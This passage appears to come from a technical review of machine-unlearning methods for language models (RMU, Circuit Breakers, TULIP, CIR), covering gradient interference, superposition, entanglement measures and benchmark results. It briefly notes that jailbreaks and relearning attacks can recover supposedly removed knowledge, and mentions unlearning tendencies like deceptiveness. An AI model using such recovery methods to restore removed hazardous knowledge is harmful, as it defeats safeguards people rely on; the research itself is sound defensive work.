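| The capital of Spain, in English | 84% |
| The capital of France, in German | 54% |
| The capital of France, in Spanish | 48% |
| The capital of France, in Russian | 16% |
| The capital of France, in Portuguese | 4% |
| What salt, diamond and other substances contain | 7–10% |
| The nationality of Napoleon or Mozart | 4–12% |
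| "The library is quiet" | −1% |

At a single layer and position, a product of 0.84 is only possible if both cosines are at least 0.84. Sondej and Yang also plotted parts of the vectors that enter an MLP in the middle of the network just before the answer. The activations for different capitals look very similar, and the gradients look similar too, though less so. Similar gradients make sense, since the unembedding rows for "Paris" and "Madrid" presumably have much in common.

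The gradient can also distinguish two sentences. The activation just before the answer depends only on the prompt, so it is the same whether a true or a false answer follows. False statements were still not disrupted, and any difference between the true and false cases must come from the gradients.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that the Portuguese sentence, which states the same fact and also ends in "Paris", overlaps less with the English update than "Salt contains sodium" does. Sondej and Yang point out that the update transfers substantially only to German and Spanish, where the word before the answer ("ist" and "es") resembles the English "is". That word can't be the whole cause, since questions about capitals that avoided it were also affected. But the update clearly follows the wording of the sentence more closely than the fact. It would damage a fact the model should keep,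 yet leave the target fact nearly intact in Russian and Portuguese, where it would have to be unlearned separately. Sondej and Yang compare this with an earlier finding about ROME, a method for editing single facts, where a change to facts about "cheese" did not carry over to "fromage".

The 84% figure measures the overlap of gradient directions from one forward and backward pass, according to Sondej and colleagues, who reprinted the comparison in the RepSelect paper. No unlearning was run to obtain it. It therefore predicts the effect of one small step, and only if the two gradients are about equally large. A full unlearning run takes many steps, often with a retain loss that counteracts damage to other knowledge. The figure also comes from one fact in one small model. The general pattern is probably real, because the overlap is so much higher for the same template (84%) than for distant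 facts (around 8%), but the exact numbers shouldn't be carried over to other models.

### Masking weights, or whole rows and columns

An obvious remedy is to mask the weights where the update does damage, leaving them unchanged. One earlier method changes a weight only if the unlearning update and the retain update agree on the sign of the change. Sondej and Yang tested how well masking works on the France update, using three more sentences. "France's capital is Paris" should be forgotten along with the original, so they counted the effect on it as transfer. They counted the effect on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" as disruption. They chose which weights to mask using a control fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome", because in practice nobody can list every fact that needs protection.

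Masking individual weights left disruption equal to 33% of the transfer, and masking whole rows and columns of the matrix left 5%.

The interference formula accounts for the difference. For a single position, the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ contributes

$$(g_{1,i}\, g_{2,i})\,(a_{1,j}\, a_{2,j})$$

to the spill-over. If entry $j$ of the activation is large in both sentences, it scales up the contributions of the entire column, and a gradient entry that is large in both does the same for an entire row. The disruption therefore appears as stripes across the matrix. Italy's pattern never matches Spain's weight by weight, so a mask built from single weights lets some harmful ones through. The stripes match much better.

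Masking column $j$ has the same effect as zeroing entry $j$ of the activation, and masking row $i$ has the same effect as zeroing entry $i$ of the output gradient. The filter can therefore work on these two vectors before they are multiplied, which takes less memory than masking the full matrix.

The test covers one matrix and one fact, and the conditions were favourable because the control has exactly the same template as the fact it stands in for. A retain set of ordinary web text would resemble the facts at risk much less closely than Italy resembles Spain, so 5% is probably near the best case.

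### Why single neurons are the wrong unit

Setting one entry of an activation vector to zero switches off one neuron. In the toy vectors, this removes only the shared feature, because each feature has its own neuron. In real networks, Sondej and Yang still had difficulty separating the disruption from the rest by masking single entries. They attribute this to superposition, where features share neurons.

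The idea comes from interpretability research, where a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about France". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that some neurons match a single feature, but that these seem to be rare in large language models. To see why, they trained very small networks on artificial data. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on many inputs, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When features are sparse, meaning each is active on only a few inputs, such networks can store more features than they have dimensions, but the directions then overlap and the features interfere with one another.

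This arrangement is called superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states the hypothesis as $m \gg d$, with $m$ features in $d$ dimensions. At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the features have to use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The resulting overlap is small in a space with many dimensions. For example, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64.

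*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions that make the overlap tolerable. Few features are active on any one input, so most possible collisions never happen, and the model can tolerate errors too small to spoil its predictions. Rare features meet these conditions best, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others. A feature for a fact about one capital is rare, while one like "a city name comes next" is frequent. If language models follow the same pattern, the frequent features that spread an update should be easier to find than the rare ones that hold the fact.

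A small example shows how masking neurons goes wrong. Suppose the shared feature points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the France feature along $(0.8, -0.6)$. These directions are perpendicular, but each feature uses both neurons. Switching off the second neuron removes 64% of the shared feature's squared length and 36% of the France feature's. What remains of each lies along the first neuron, so later layers can no longer separate them. Subtracting the component along $(0.6, 0.8)$, by contrast, removes the shared feature completely and leaves the France feature unchanged.

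This example has no superposition, since it has two features in two dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions that neurons responding to several features don't prove superposition. Masking neurons fails when features don't line up with neurons, whether or not there are more features than dimensions. Superposition does matter for subtracting a direction, because the subtraction also removes part of every feature that overlaps with that direction. At a cosine of 1/64, a feature loses about 0.02% of its squared length, which is negligible, but features with related meanings could overlap a good deal more.

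The effect of removing neurons may not last, either. Sondej and Yang cite Lo and colleagues, who found that after a concept's neurons are removed, a model can quickly relearn the concept by repurposing other neurons with similar meanings.

### Measuring entanglement between whole sets

A forget set and a retain set can each hold thousands of texts, so comparing them sentence by sentence is impractical. Researchers instead turn every text into one vector, commonly the average of its tokens' hidden states at some layer, and ask how far the two clouds of vectors overlap. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score for this. In the version of Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, it is

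$$E = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \lVert \phi_i - \mu_R \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} \lVert \phi_j - \mu_F \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu_R - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_F - \mu \rVert^2}$$

where $F$ and $R$ are the forget and retain sets, $\phi$ is the vector for one text, $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$ are the means of the two sets, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors together. The numerator is the spread within the two clouds, and the denominator grows with the distance between them. A high $E$ therefore means heavy entanglement. The original version has an extra factor of ½ in the denominator, so it gives values twice as large.

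Because $E$ uses only means and spreads, it can miss differences in shape. With forget values $\{-1, 1\}$ and retain values $\{-3, 3\}$, both means are 0 and $E$ is infinite, even though the two sets share no values. It therefore helps to report other measures too. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps both clouds into another space with a kernel function and takes the distance between their means there. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, it is also sensitive to shape. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one cloud into the other. In this example it is 2. For both measures, a higher value means less entanglement.

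All three can improve without any forgetting. Take forget values $\{1, 3\}$ and retain values $\{-1, 1\}$. The means are 2 and 0, the overall mean is 1, and the spread within each set is 1, so

$$E = \frac{1 + 1}{1 + 1} = 1$$

Now add 4 to each forget value, which gives $\{5, 7\}$. The overall mean moves to 3, the spreads stay the same, and

$$E = \frac{1 + 1}{9 + 9} \approx 0.11$$

The 2-Wasserstein distance rises from 2 to 6. By either measure the sets are now far less entangled, but the two forget values still differ by 2, as before, and a later layer could subtract the 4. If the difference between them encoded which of two cities is a capital, that information would still be there. A low $E$ after unlearning is evidence that the sets have been separated, but not that the information has been erased. The same caution applies to the large drops in $E$ that Tang and Khanna report for CLReg,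 their contrastive method.

Researchers can also measure $E$ before unlearning to predict how difficult it will be to change one set without the other. The prediction is incomplete because $E$ compares hidden states at one layer and leaves out the gradients, the other factor in the interference formula.

### The correlation in image models

Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on image classifiers. They ranked the training images by the distance of their embeddings from the overall mean and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. On CIFAR-10, the sets had average scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then ran several unlearning algorithms on each set and checked how closely the accuracy on forgotten, retained and new images matched that of a network retrained without the forget set.

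Every algorithm did worse on the highly entangled sets than on the less entangled ones, and the drop was largest for methods that train on wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues suspect that when a forget image and a retain image are close in the embedding space, teaching the network a wrong label for one also teaches it that label for the other.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports that erasing the concept "horse" can also spoil pictures of donkeys and zebras, and that the damage is greater when the concepts are more entangled.

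In the classifier experiments, though, the network stayed the same and the forget set changed. Images far from the mean may also be less typical, and Zhao and colleagues found separately that images the network has memorised more strongly are harder to unlearn. So their comparison can't fully separate the effect of entanglement from the effects of other image properties.

### Changing the model instead of the data

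Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and the algorithms fixed and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia (about 3.7 billion tokens). The forget set was all articles classified as biology (3.7% of the tokens). Articles on medicine, chemistry and the earth sciences formed an adjacent set, which the unlearning algorithms never trained on, and the remaining articles were the retain set.

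To vary the entanglement, they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method that confines one subject to a small part of the network. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. While SGTM is on, it treats texts in three ways:

- A biology text updates only the reserved weights.
- A random tenth of the other texts pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
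- All remaining texts train the whole network as usual.

SGTM was originally used to delete a subject by removing the reserved weights after training. Wybitul and colleagues kept those weights because they wanted only the side effect of making biology less entangled with everything else. They trained six models, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps and normal training before that.

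They confirmed the side effect in the final layer's hidden states using the entanglement score, MMD and a sliced 2-Wasserstein distance. The sliced version averages over 512 one-dimensional projections because the full distance is hard to estimate in many dimensions. By all three measures, biology separated further from the retain texts as the share of SGTM steps grew. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which split the models into two clusters. The retain and adjacent texts also separated, though only a quarter to a third as much, even though SGTM treats them alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that medical and chemical articles contain biology that the classifier did not label.

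They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, with several settings each and five random seeds per setting. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) is gradient ascent with extra weight on the tokens that the model predicts confidently, plus a retain loss. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The third method was RMU. To compare the models, Wybitul and colleagues measured how much each model's loss on other texts had risen when its loss on biology reached 0.4 above its starting value.

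| Method | Retain cost in the most entangled model, relative to the most disentangled ones | Same comparison on adjacent texts |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times | About 4 times |
| WDR | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times | No clear order |

The result for WGA is the most convincing. The models fall into the same two clusters as in the entanglement measurements, and the most entangled model suffers the most damage to retained knowledge at every level of forgetting. RMU's fourfold difference is between very small amounts, since RMU does about a hundredth as much of this damage as WDR, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the disentangled ones. The effect for WDR may be weak because its loss contains no forget texts, so there is no update on biology to spread through shared features.

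Wybitul and colleagues regard the experiment as direct evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. They rule out differences in the data or the algorithm, which earlier studies could not, but acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have altered other properties of the models too.

SGTM was built to concentrate a subject in a few weights, so the disentangled models probably also store biology in fewer places. Wybitul and colleagues list the location of knowledge as the other structural property that should affect how cleanly it can be removed. Their experiment can't show how much of the fourfold difference is due to separate representations and how much to concentrated storage. They also used only one model for each level of SGTM, and the five seeds vary only the unlearning, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the irregularities,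 such as the good result for RMU at 20%.

Shared representations plausibly cause much of the damage to knowledge meant to be kept, because the interference formula predicts this kind of damage for gradient ascent from the overlap alone. The experiment doesn't show whether forgetting also lasts longer in a disentangled model, since Wybitul and colleagues ran no relearning attacks.

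## Losses on hidden states with a random, orthogonal or answer-specific target

A loss on the output can leave the answer intact in the network's middle layers, so several methods compute the forgetting loss there. Such a loss needs a target for the hidden state of a prompt like "The capital of France is". RMU uses a random vector. Circuit Breakers and CIR accept any vector orthogonal to the original hidden state, and TULIP accepts any vector orthogonal to the unembedding matrix's row for "Paris". All of these methods add a retain term, and they depend on it more than is apparent from their formulas.

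### RMU's random target

RMU works at a single layer. Before training, it draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed. Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_f\, \lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_r\, \lVert h - h^0 \rVert^2$$

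Here $h$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of a text, and $h^0$ is the same vector in the original model. The coefficient $c$ sets the length of the target and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. In the main experiments on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, the chosen layer is 7, $c$ is 6.5 and $\alpha$ is 1,200. Training changes only the weights of layers 5, 6 and 7.

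RMU draws the entries of $u$ uniformly from between 0 and 1, so they are all positive, and two separate draws would have a cosine of about 0.75. This makes the direction less random than its name suggests, but it is still unrelated to the meaning of any text, which is enough for RMU to work.

If training succeeds completely, every forget text has the hidden state $cu$ plus a small error. The layers above then receive almost the same input for a question about France as for one about chemistry, so they can't give each its own answer. Huu-Tien and colleagues show that, to first order, the logits follow a normal distribution around one fixed vector, whatever the prompt. They expected this to make the model less confident, and tested this prediction on 3,260 WMDP questions. After RMU, the highest logit at each generated token was typically lower and varied less than in the original model.

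The same argument explains why RMU resists a common kind of jailbreak that uses gradients to find prompt words that bring back an answer. If the hidden state is nearly constant, changing a word in the prompt barely affects the loss, so the gradient gives the search little guidance. Other jailbreaks still extract the knowledge from RMU models, as Deeb and Roger noted, so this resistance is not evidence that the knowledge is gone.

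### How the layer and the coefficient interact

A larger $c$ lowered accuracy on WMDP further, but also lowered it on MMLU. The choice of layer mattered even more. Huu-Tien and colleagues held $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU at each layer from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10 but had little effect from layer 11 upwards.

They trace this to the length of the hidden states, which grows with depth. In the early layers, the hidden states of forget texts start shorter than 6.5 and lengthen towards it during training. In the later layers, they start longer than 6.5 and keep their length throughout training, and the forget loss never converges.

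The formula alone doesn't explain this, since the gradient of the forget term is proportional to $h - cu$ and is large when $h$ is far too long. A plausible reason is that layers can only add to the residual stream. The trained layers can lengthen $h$ towards $cu$ by adding much the same vector for every forget text, but to shorten it they have to cancel what earlier layers added, which differs from text to text. Huu-Tien and colleagues also found, in three models, that a fixed amount of noise disturbed deeper layers less, so the same change would have less effect there.

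Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, ties the length of the target to the length of the original hidden state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adaptive}} = \mathbb{E}_f\, \big\lVert h - \beta\, \lVert h^0 \rVert\, u \big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_r\, \lVert h - h^0 \rVert^2$$

With the reported value of $\beta = 5$, the target is five times as long as the original vector at any depth. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, this cut accuracy by 15.6% more than RMU did at the same layers on WMDP's biology questions, and by 9.6% more on its cybersecurity questions. It also makes tuning quicker, because $c$ no longer has to be tuned separately for each layer, though $\beta$ still has to be found by trial.

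Adaptive RMU has a smaller advantage at layer 7, where RMU already works. RMU lowered accuracy on biology from 63.7% to 28.8%, and Adaptive RMU lowered it to 23.7%, about the level of guessing. MMLU fell from 58.1% to 56.8% with RMU and to 55.0% with Adaptive RMU, so part of the improvement at that layer may come from a stronger intervention that also does more damage to general knowledge.

### Why a cosine is a poor measure of removal

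Circuit Breakers, a method by Zou and colleagues, doesn't specify where the hidden state should go, only that it should point away from where it was. As Sondej and Yang describe it, the loss is the cosine between the current and the original residual stream, clipped at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h, h^0)\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

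Sondej and Yang point out that training can lower this loss without removing anything. For example, if the original hidden state is $(3, 4, 0)$, which has length 5, adding a vector of length 50 along the unused third axis lowers the cosine from 1 to about 0.1, although both original entries are still there. Shrinking the original state to a tenth of its length removes most of its content but leaves the cosine at 1.

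| New hidden state | Cosine with $(3, 4, 0)$ | Dot product with $(3, 4, 0)$, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 4, 0)$, unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| $(3, 4, 50)$, large unrelated vector added | 0.10 | 1 |
| $(0.3, 0.4, 0)$, shrunk to a tenth | 1 | 0.1 |
| $(4, -3, 0)$, turned through a right angle | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent even has a tendency to add length. Writing $\hat{h}$ and $\hat{h}^0$ for the two vectors scaled to length one,

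$$\nabla_h \cos(h, h^0) = \frac{1}{\lVert h \rVert}\left(\hat{h}^0 - \cos(h, h^0)\, \hat{h}\right)$$

This vector is always perpendicular to $h$, so by Pythagoras a step along it makes $h$ longer. This holds only approximately in a network, because training changes the weights and not $h$ itself, but Sondej and Yang observed that activations tended to grow under cosine-based losses.

The added vector is harmful because each module normalises the residual stream before processing it. In the example, the original content would reach the next module at about a tenth of its former strength, which would weaken the sentence's general features as much as the fact. The damage is also easy to reverse in principle, since a layer that subtracted the added vector would restore the original content.

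The dot product $h \cdot h^0$ avoids the problem. Its gradient with respect to $h$ is $h^0$, so descent subtracts a multiple of the original vector, and adding anything perpendicular to $h^0$ leaves the loss unchanged. It needs the clip at zero because otherwise $(-30, -40, 0)$ would have a lower loss than $(0, 0, 0)$ and the loss would have no lower bound, which is the same flaw that makes gradient ascent collapse.

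Sondej and Yang compared the dot-product and cosine losses on Llama-3.1-8B, along with a loss that just shrinks the activations. For the same amount of forgetting, the dot product disrupted the model much less than the cosine did. All three runs used CIR's filter on the update, so the choice of loss still matters even with a filter.

### Acting on the MLP's output

Sondej and Yang also moved the loss. The residual stream at a given layer holds everything that attention and all the earlier layers have written to it, and training can lower a loss on the stream by changing any of that. They apply the dot product to each MLP's own output $m$, before it joins the stream:

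$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLP}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(m \cdot m^0)}{\text{average of } \lVert m^0 \rVert^2}\right]$$

The denominator stops later layers, whose outputs are larger, from dominating the sum. The loss skips the first position because every text has the same start marker there, so changing its output would disrupt all of them. A retain term penalises changes to the residual stream on retain texts, as in Circuit Breakers.

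According to Sondej and Yang, acting on MLP outputs improves the trade-off between forgetting and disruption by 40%. They base this on a search over five bands of layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They stopped each run once it had caused 0.5% disruption, ran a relearning attack and measured accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. With CIR's filter, the MLP loss gave lower accuracy than the Circuit Breakers loss in every band, by 3.6 to 10.4 points. The best band was layers 6 to 12, where accuracy was 37.4% with the MLP loss and 43.7% with the Circuit Breakers loss.

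They don't explain how these figures lead to 40%. The Circuit Breakers loss also uses a cosine, so the comparison seems to change both the measure and where it applies. Some of the gain credited to MLP outputs may therefore come from the dot product.

### TULIP: a different layer for each prompt

RMU, Circuit Breakers and CIR's loss all act at layers fixed in advance. Kim and colleagues argue against fixing the layers because their grafting experiment showed that the depth at which a model completes its answer varies between prompts. Measuring that depth directly requires a reference model that was never trained on the forget set, so TULIP estimates it with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation $\phi$ and unembedding matrix to an intermediate hidden state and reads off the highest-scoring token. TULIP's layer $\hat{\ell}$ for a prompt is the earliest one at which the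 correct token scores highest and continues to do so at every later layer.

At that layer, the forget loss is the squared cosine between the normalised hidden state and the answer's row $E_t$ in the unembedding matrix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TULIP}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\cos\big(\phi(h_{\hat{\ell}}),\, E_t\big)^2\right]$$

The square puts the minimum at a right angle, so the loss doesn't push the hidden state on to the opposite side. Its gradient reaches only the layers up to $\hat{\ell}$ and leaves the ones that decode the answer alone. But a layer that completes the answer for one prompt may only decode it for another, so the retain term covers every layer:

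$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert h_\ell - h_\ell^0 \rVert^2\right]$$

In principle, Sondej and Yang's objection applies here too, since a large unrelated vector would also lower this cosine.

Kim and colleagues tested TULIP on TOFU, on WMDP and on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts between companies and people. On TOFU and PISTOL they measured forget quality, the same p-value as before, where higher is better. The table also includes LUNAR, a method that steers the hidden states of forget texts towards ones that produce refusals.

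| Method | TOFU, 1% / 5% / 10% of authors (forget quality) | PISTOL (forget quality) | WMDP, cybersecurity / biology (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.84 / 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.25 | 26.8% / 46.0% |
| RMU | 0.54 / 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.01 | 34.9% / 45.2% |
| LUNAR | 0.62 / 0.54 / 0.16 | 0.08 | 40.8% / 55.3% |
| TULIP | 0.97 / 0.89 / 0.72 | 0.80 | 26.7% / 37.0% |

These figures come from Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, Llama-2-7B on PISTOL and Zephyr-7B on WMDP. The PISTOL result is the most relevant to entanglement because the model has to forget one contract between two companies that both appear in other contracts it should keep. This is much like having to forget France's capital without forgetting Spain's.

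On a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, LUNAR beat TULIP by 0.37 to 0.16 with 10% of the authors to forget. Unlearning biology with TULIP lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.9% to 52.8%, although the other methods did no better. TULIP's forget quality stayed high when Kim and colleagues rephrased the questions (0.81) and when they rounded the weights to 8 bits (0.92), but it fell to 0.30 at 4 bits, below both LUNAR and RMU. They suspect that a change along a single direction is too localised to survive such coarse rounding. These tests involve no further training, so they don't show how well TULIP would resist a relearning attack.

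Kim and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from the choice of layer by applying the losses of Gradient Difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU at TULIP's layer. Forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.39 for RMU and from 0.39 to 0.55 for NPO. It stayed near zero for Gradient Difference, whose score on retained knowledge rose from 0.80 to 0.94. TULIP's forget quality was 0.997, so its target seems to matter as well as its layer. Each figure comes from a single run, and NPO's forget quality had varied widely between runs.

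The best layer evidently depends on the loss. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 of 32, and CIR's loss worked best at 6 to 12. When Kim and colleagues applied TULIP's loss at one fixed layer for all prompts, forget quality peaked near the second-to-last layer. This makes sense because TULIP's loss is built on the answer's unembedding row, so it has little to remove until the answer can be read from the hidden state using that row. The tests also differ, since TOFU's facts were inserted by fine-tuning and WMDP's were learned in pretraining.

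### Why RMU ranks differently from paper to paper

RMU is a common baseline, and its reported performance ranges from the best in a table to almost no effect.

| Comparison | Measure of forgetting | Common limit on disruption | Relearning attack on RMU | Result for RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huu-Tien and colleagues | WMDP accuracy | No | No | Biology falls from 63.7% to 28.8%; MMLU loses 1.3 points |
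| Kim and colleagues | WMDP accuracy | No | No | Biology falls from 64.7% to 45.2%; MMLU loses 7.7 points |
| Tang and Khanna | Score combining WMDP-cyber and MMLU accuracy | No | No | 0.677, the highest in the table |
| Sondej and colleagues | Probability of the answer | Yes | Yes | Barely changes on WMDP-Bio, even before the attack |

Tang and Khanna score each method by the harmonic mean of its MMLU accuracy and its progress in lowering cybersecurity accuracy from 44.0% to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 28.2%, which is 83% of the way, and kept MMLU accuracy at 57.1%, for a score of 0.677. SimNPO with their contrastive term CLReg lowered it to 26.0%, or 95% of the way, with MMLU accuracy at 52.2%, for a score of 0.674.

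Although the two scores are nearly tied, RMU lost one point on MMLU compared with the original model, while SimNPO with CLReg lost almost six. A method that reduced cybersecurity accuracy to guessing without lowering MMLU accuracy would score only 0.735, so the score leaves little room to distinguish good methods. The RMU figures also come from a model released by RMU's developers, which Tang and Khanna chose not to retune, whereas they tuned the other methods themselves.

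RMU scores poorly on TOFU's forget quality, which measures how closely the unlearned model matches a reference model. With Llama-3.1-8B, Tang and Khanna found that RMU lowered the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.3%, further than any other method they tested, but had the worst forget quality, with a p-value of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. The reference model still produces plausible guesses about the forgotten authors, and a random target destroys those guesses too. Such overshooting isn't penalized on WMDP, where the aim is only to bring accuracy down to chance.

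Sondej and colleagues limited disruption to a KL divergence of 0.01 on 128 Wikipedia passages. Within that limit, RMU hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's answer probability on WMDP-Bio. The relearning attack therefore can't be the main reason for RMU's poor result there, since there was little forgetting to undo. RMU's good results on MMLU are consistent with this, because a model's predictions can shift on ordinary text while its multiple-choice answers stay mostly the same. A limit on KL divergence may stop a run that looks harmless on MMLU.

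The training texts also differed. Huu-Tien and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set, which protects the kind of text Sondej and colleagues use to measure disruption. Sondej and colleagues used biology pages from the web as their retain set and short single-fact sentences as their forget set. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

RMU did have an effect in another of their tests, in which they put five worked examples before each question and retuned every method for that setting. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 29.4% with RMU, compared with 51.7% without unlearning and 51.1% with NPO.

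Some of the disagreement remains even when studies use the same metric. Huu-Tien and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both ran RMU on Zephyr-7B and measured accuracy on the same benchmark, but Kim and colleagues found less forgetting of biology and more damage to the model. Different settings are a likely cause, because RMU depends heavily on matching the coefficient to the layer. Well-tuned RMU can make a model fail questions about a field with only a small loss of general accuracy, but Deeb and Roger's retraining tests showed that this doesn't make the forgetting durable.

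### A target does not make an update selective

A loss on hidden states specifies what should change for the forget texts, but not which features should produce the change. The weight update is still a sum of outer products, so it also affects any text whose activations overlap with those of the forget texts.

Adaptive RMU shows this clearly. Take the matrix that writes the MLP's output to the residual stream at the chosen layer, with input activations $a_t$. The output gradient there is proportional to $h - 5\lVert h^0 \rVert u$. At the first step $h = h^0$, so the target is five times as long as $h$, and the gradient points almost exactly along $-u$ (the cosine is at least 0.98) for every token of every forget text. The forget term therefore contributes roughly

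$$\Delta W \approx k\, u \otimes \sum_t a_t$$

with a positive constant $k$. The sum over tokens favours whatever the activations have in common. In the earlier toy example, the activations were $(3, 1, 0)$ for France's capital and $(3, 0, 1)$ for Spain's, with the shared feature in the first entry. An update on the French sentence would push its own output along $u$ by $10k$ and the Spanish one by $9k$.

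The retain term has no effect at this step because the hidden states of the retain texts haven't changed yet, so its gradient is zero. It can only respond to damage that has already happened, and only on the kinds of text that the retain set contains.

The dot product has a similar weakness. If the MLP's original output is $(3, 1, 0)$, the shared feature contributes nine of the ten units in the output's dot product with itself, and the gradient pushes against that feature three times as hard as against the one for France. TULIP's target is more specific, but it is the same for every prompt whose answer is "Paris". Its results on PISTOL suggest that a retain term on every layer and a well-chosen depth can still separate closely related facts, but the separation comes from those two choices at least as much as from the target.

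The layer search by Sondej and Yang tested this directly by also including the Circuit Breakers loss without CIR's filter. After the relearning attack, accuracy across the five bands of layers was 55.2% to 57.3% without the filter and 43.7% to 52.9% with it. At layers 6 to 12, the filter lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 43.7%. These runs put Circuit Breakers at a disadvantage because they had no retain training, which the method normally relies on. But the loss and the limit on disruption were the same with and without the filter, so the improvement must come from what the filter removed from the activations and gradients before each update.

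## Removing common directions from the update

CIR and RepSelect both filter out what many texts share before changing the weights. CIR removes the shared parts completely at every step of training, while RepSelect damps them in a single accumulated gradient.

### CIR step by step

For each MLP weight matrix that it trains, CIR repeats this cycle:

1. Run the forget texts forward and backward through the model, and store each token's input activation $a_t$ and output gradient $g_t$.
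2. At the end of the epoch, compute the mean of the stored activations and the principal components of the activations around that mean. Do the same for the output gradients.
3. In the next epoch, remove from each new activation its component along the mean, then its components along the first 24 PCs. Treat the output gradients in the same way, with 36 PCs.
4. Form the update from the outer products of what is left and apply it. A training step on retain texts can follow.
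5. At the end of the epoch, recompute the means and PCs, because they drift as the weights change.

The first epoch only collects vectors and changes no weights. For an activation $a$, with $\hat{m}$ the mean scaled to length one and $v_i$ the PCs, the collapse in step 3 is

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad \tilde{a} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i$$

Only the copies that go into the update lose these components. The forward pass still uses the full activations, so the collapse itself doesn't change the model's predictions.

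Sondej and Yang chose the numbers 24 and 36 by grid search, and found that anything between 12 and 48 worked about as well for either one. The PCs could come from any collection of texts. The forget set gave the best results, and using it adds little computation because unlearning already requires running those texts through the model.

### What the collapse costs

In the earlier example, the activations were $(3, 1, 0)$ for France's capital and $(3, 0, 1)$ for Spain's. Removing the shared first entry ended the spillover, but the same effect on "Paris" then required a step ten times as large. Because the collapsed activation is shorter (1 instead of $\sqrt{10}$), this larger step moves the weights about 3.2 times as far as the plain update does. CIR scales every update to a fixed norm instead of using a learning rate, so the updates don't shrink when the collapse removes most of a vector.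 In the example, a collapsed update has about a third of the effect on "Paris" that a plain update of the same norm has, and no effect on "Madrid".

The example also shows why CIR removes the mean as well as the PCs. The shared entry is 3 in both sentences, so it has no variance, and PCA on centred vectors would miss it. But two sentences are too few to locate the shared axis. Their mean is $(3, 0.5, 0.5)$, and removing it from France's activation leaves $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$. The dot product of this vector with Spain's activation is −0.5, so a step that makes "Paris" less likely would make "Madrid" more likely. With a hundred capitals in the forget set, each with its own entry, the mean is almost exactly the shared axis. Removing it keeps 99% of the France feature, and the effect on each other capital is only −0.01.

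Collapsing the output gradients limits the directions in which the matrix's outputs move. The activation filter makes other texts less likely to trigger the change, and when they do, the gradient filter keeps their outputs from moving in the directions that most often matter for predictions. Spillover is the product of an activation overlap and a gradient overlap, so reducing each overlap to a tenth would reduce spillover to a hundredth.

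### When common does not mean irrelevant

CIR has no direct way to identify which representations are irrelevant to the target, so Sondej and Yang use frequency as a stand-in. They assume that a representation found across many texts is probably not specific to any of the facts. Frequency here means frequency within the forget set, because the PCs come from that set.

Removing common directions works if the forget set contains many unrelated facts, each in a few short sentences. The feature for France then appears in only a handful of sentences and stays in the update, while the feature for "a city name comes next" appears in many and is removed. If every forget text were about France, the France feature would also be common, so CIR would remove it from every update and edit only what distinguishes one fact about France from another.

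For this reason, Sondej and Yang doubted that CIR would work on tendencies, such as deceptiveness or seeking power. A tendency shows up across many topics, so the representations behind it are often common too. In a forget set of flattering replies, for example, flattery may be one of the most common features. They concluded that choosing what to collapse for tendencies would require a more elaborate method than PCA, and left this to later work.

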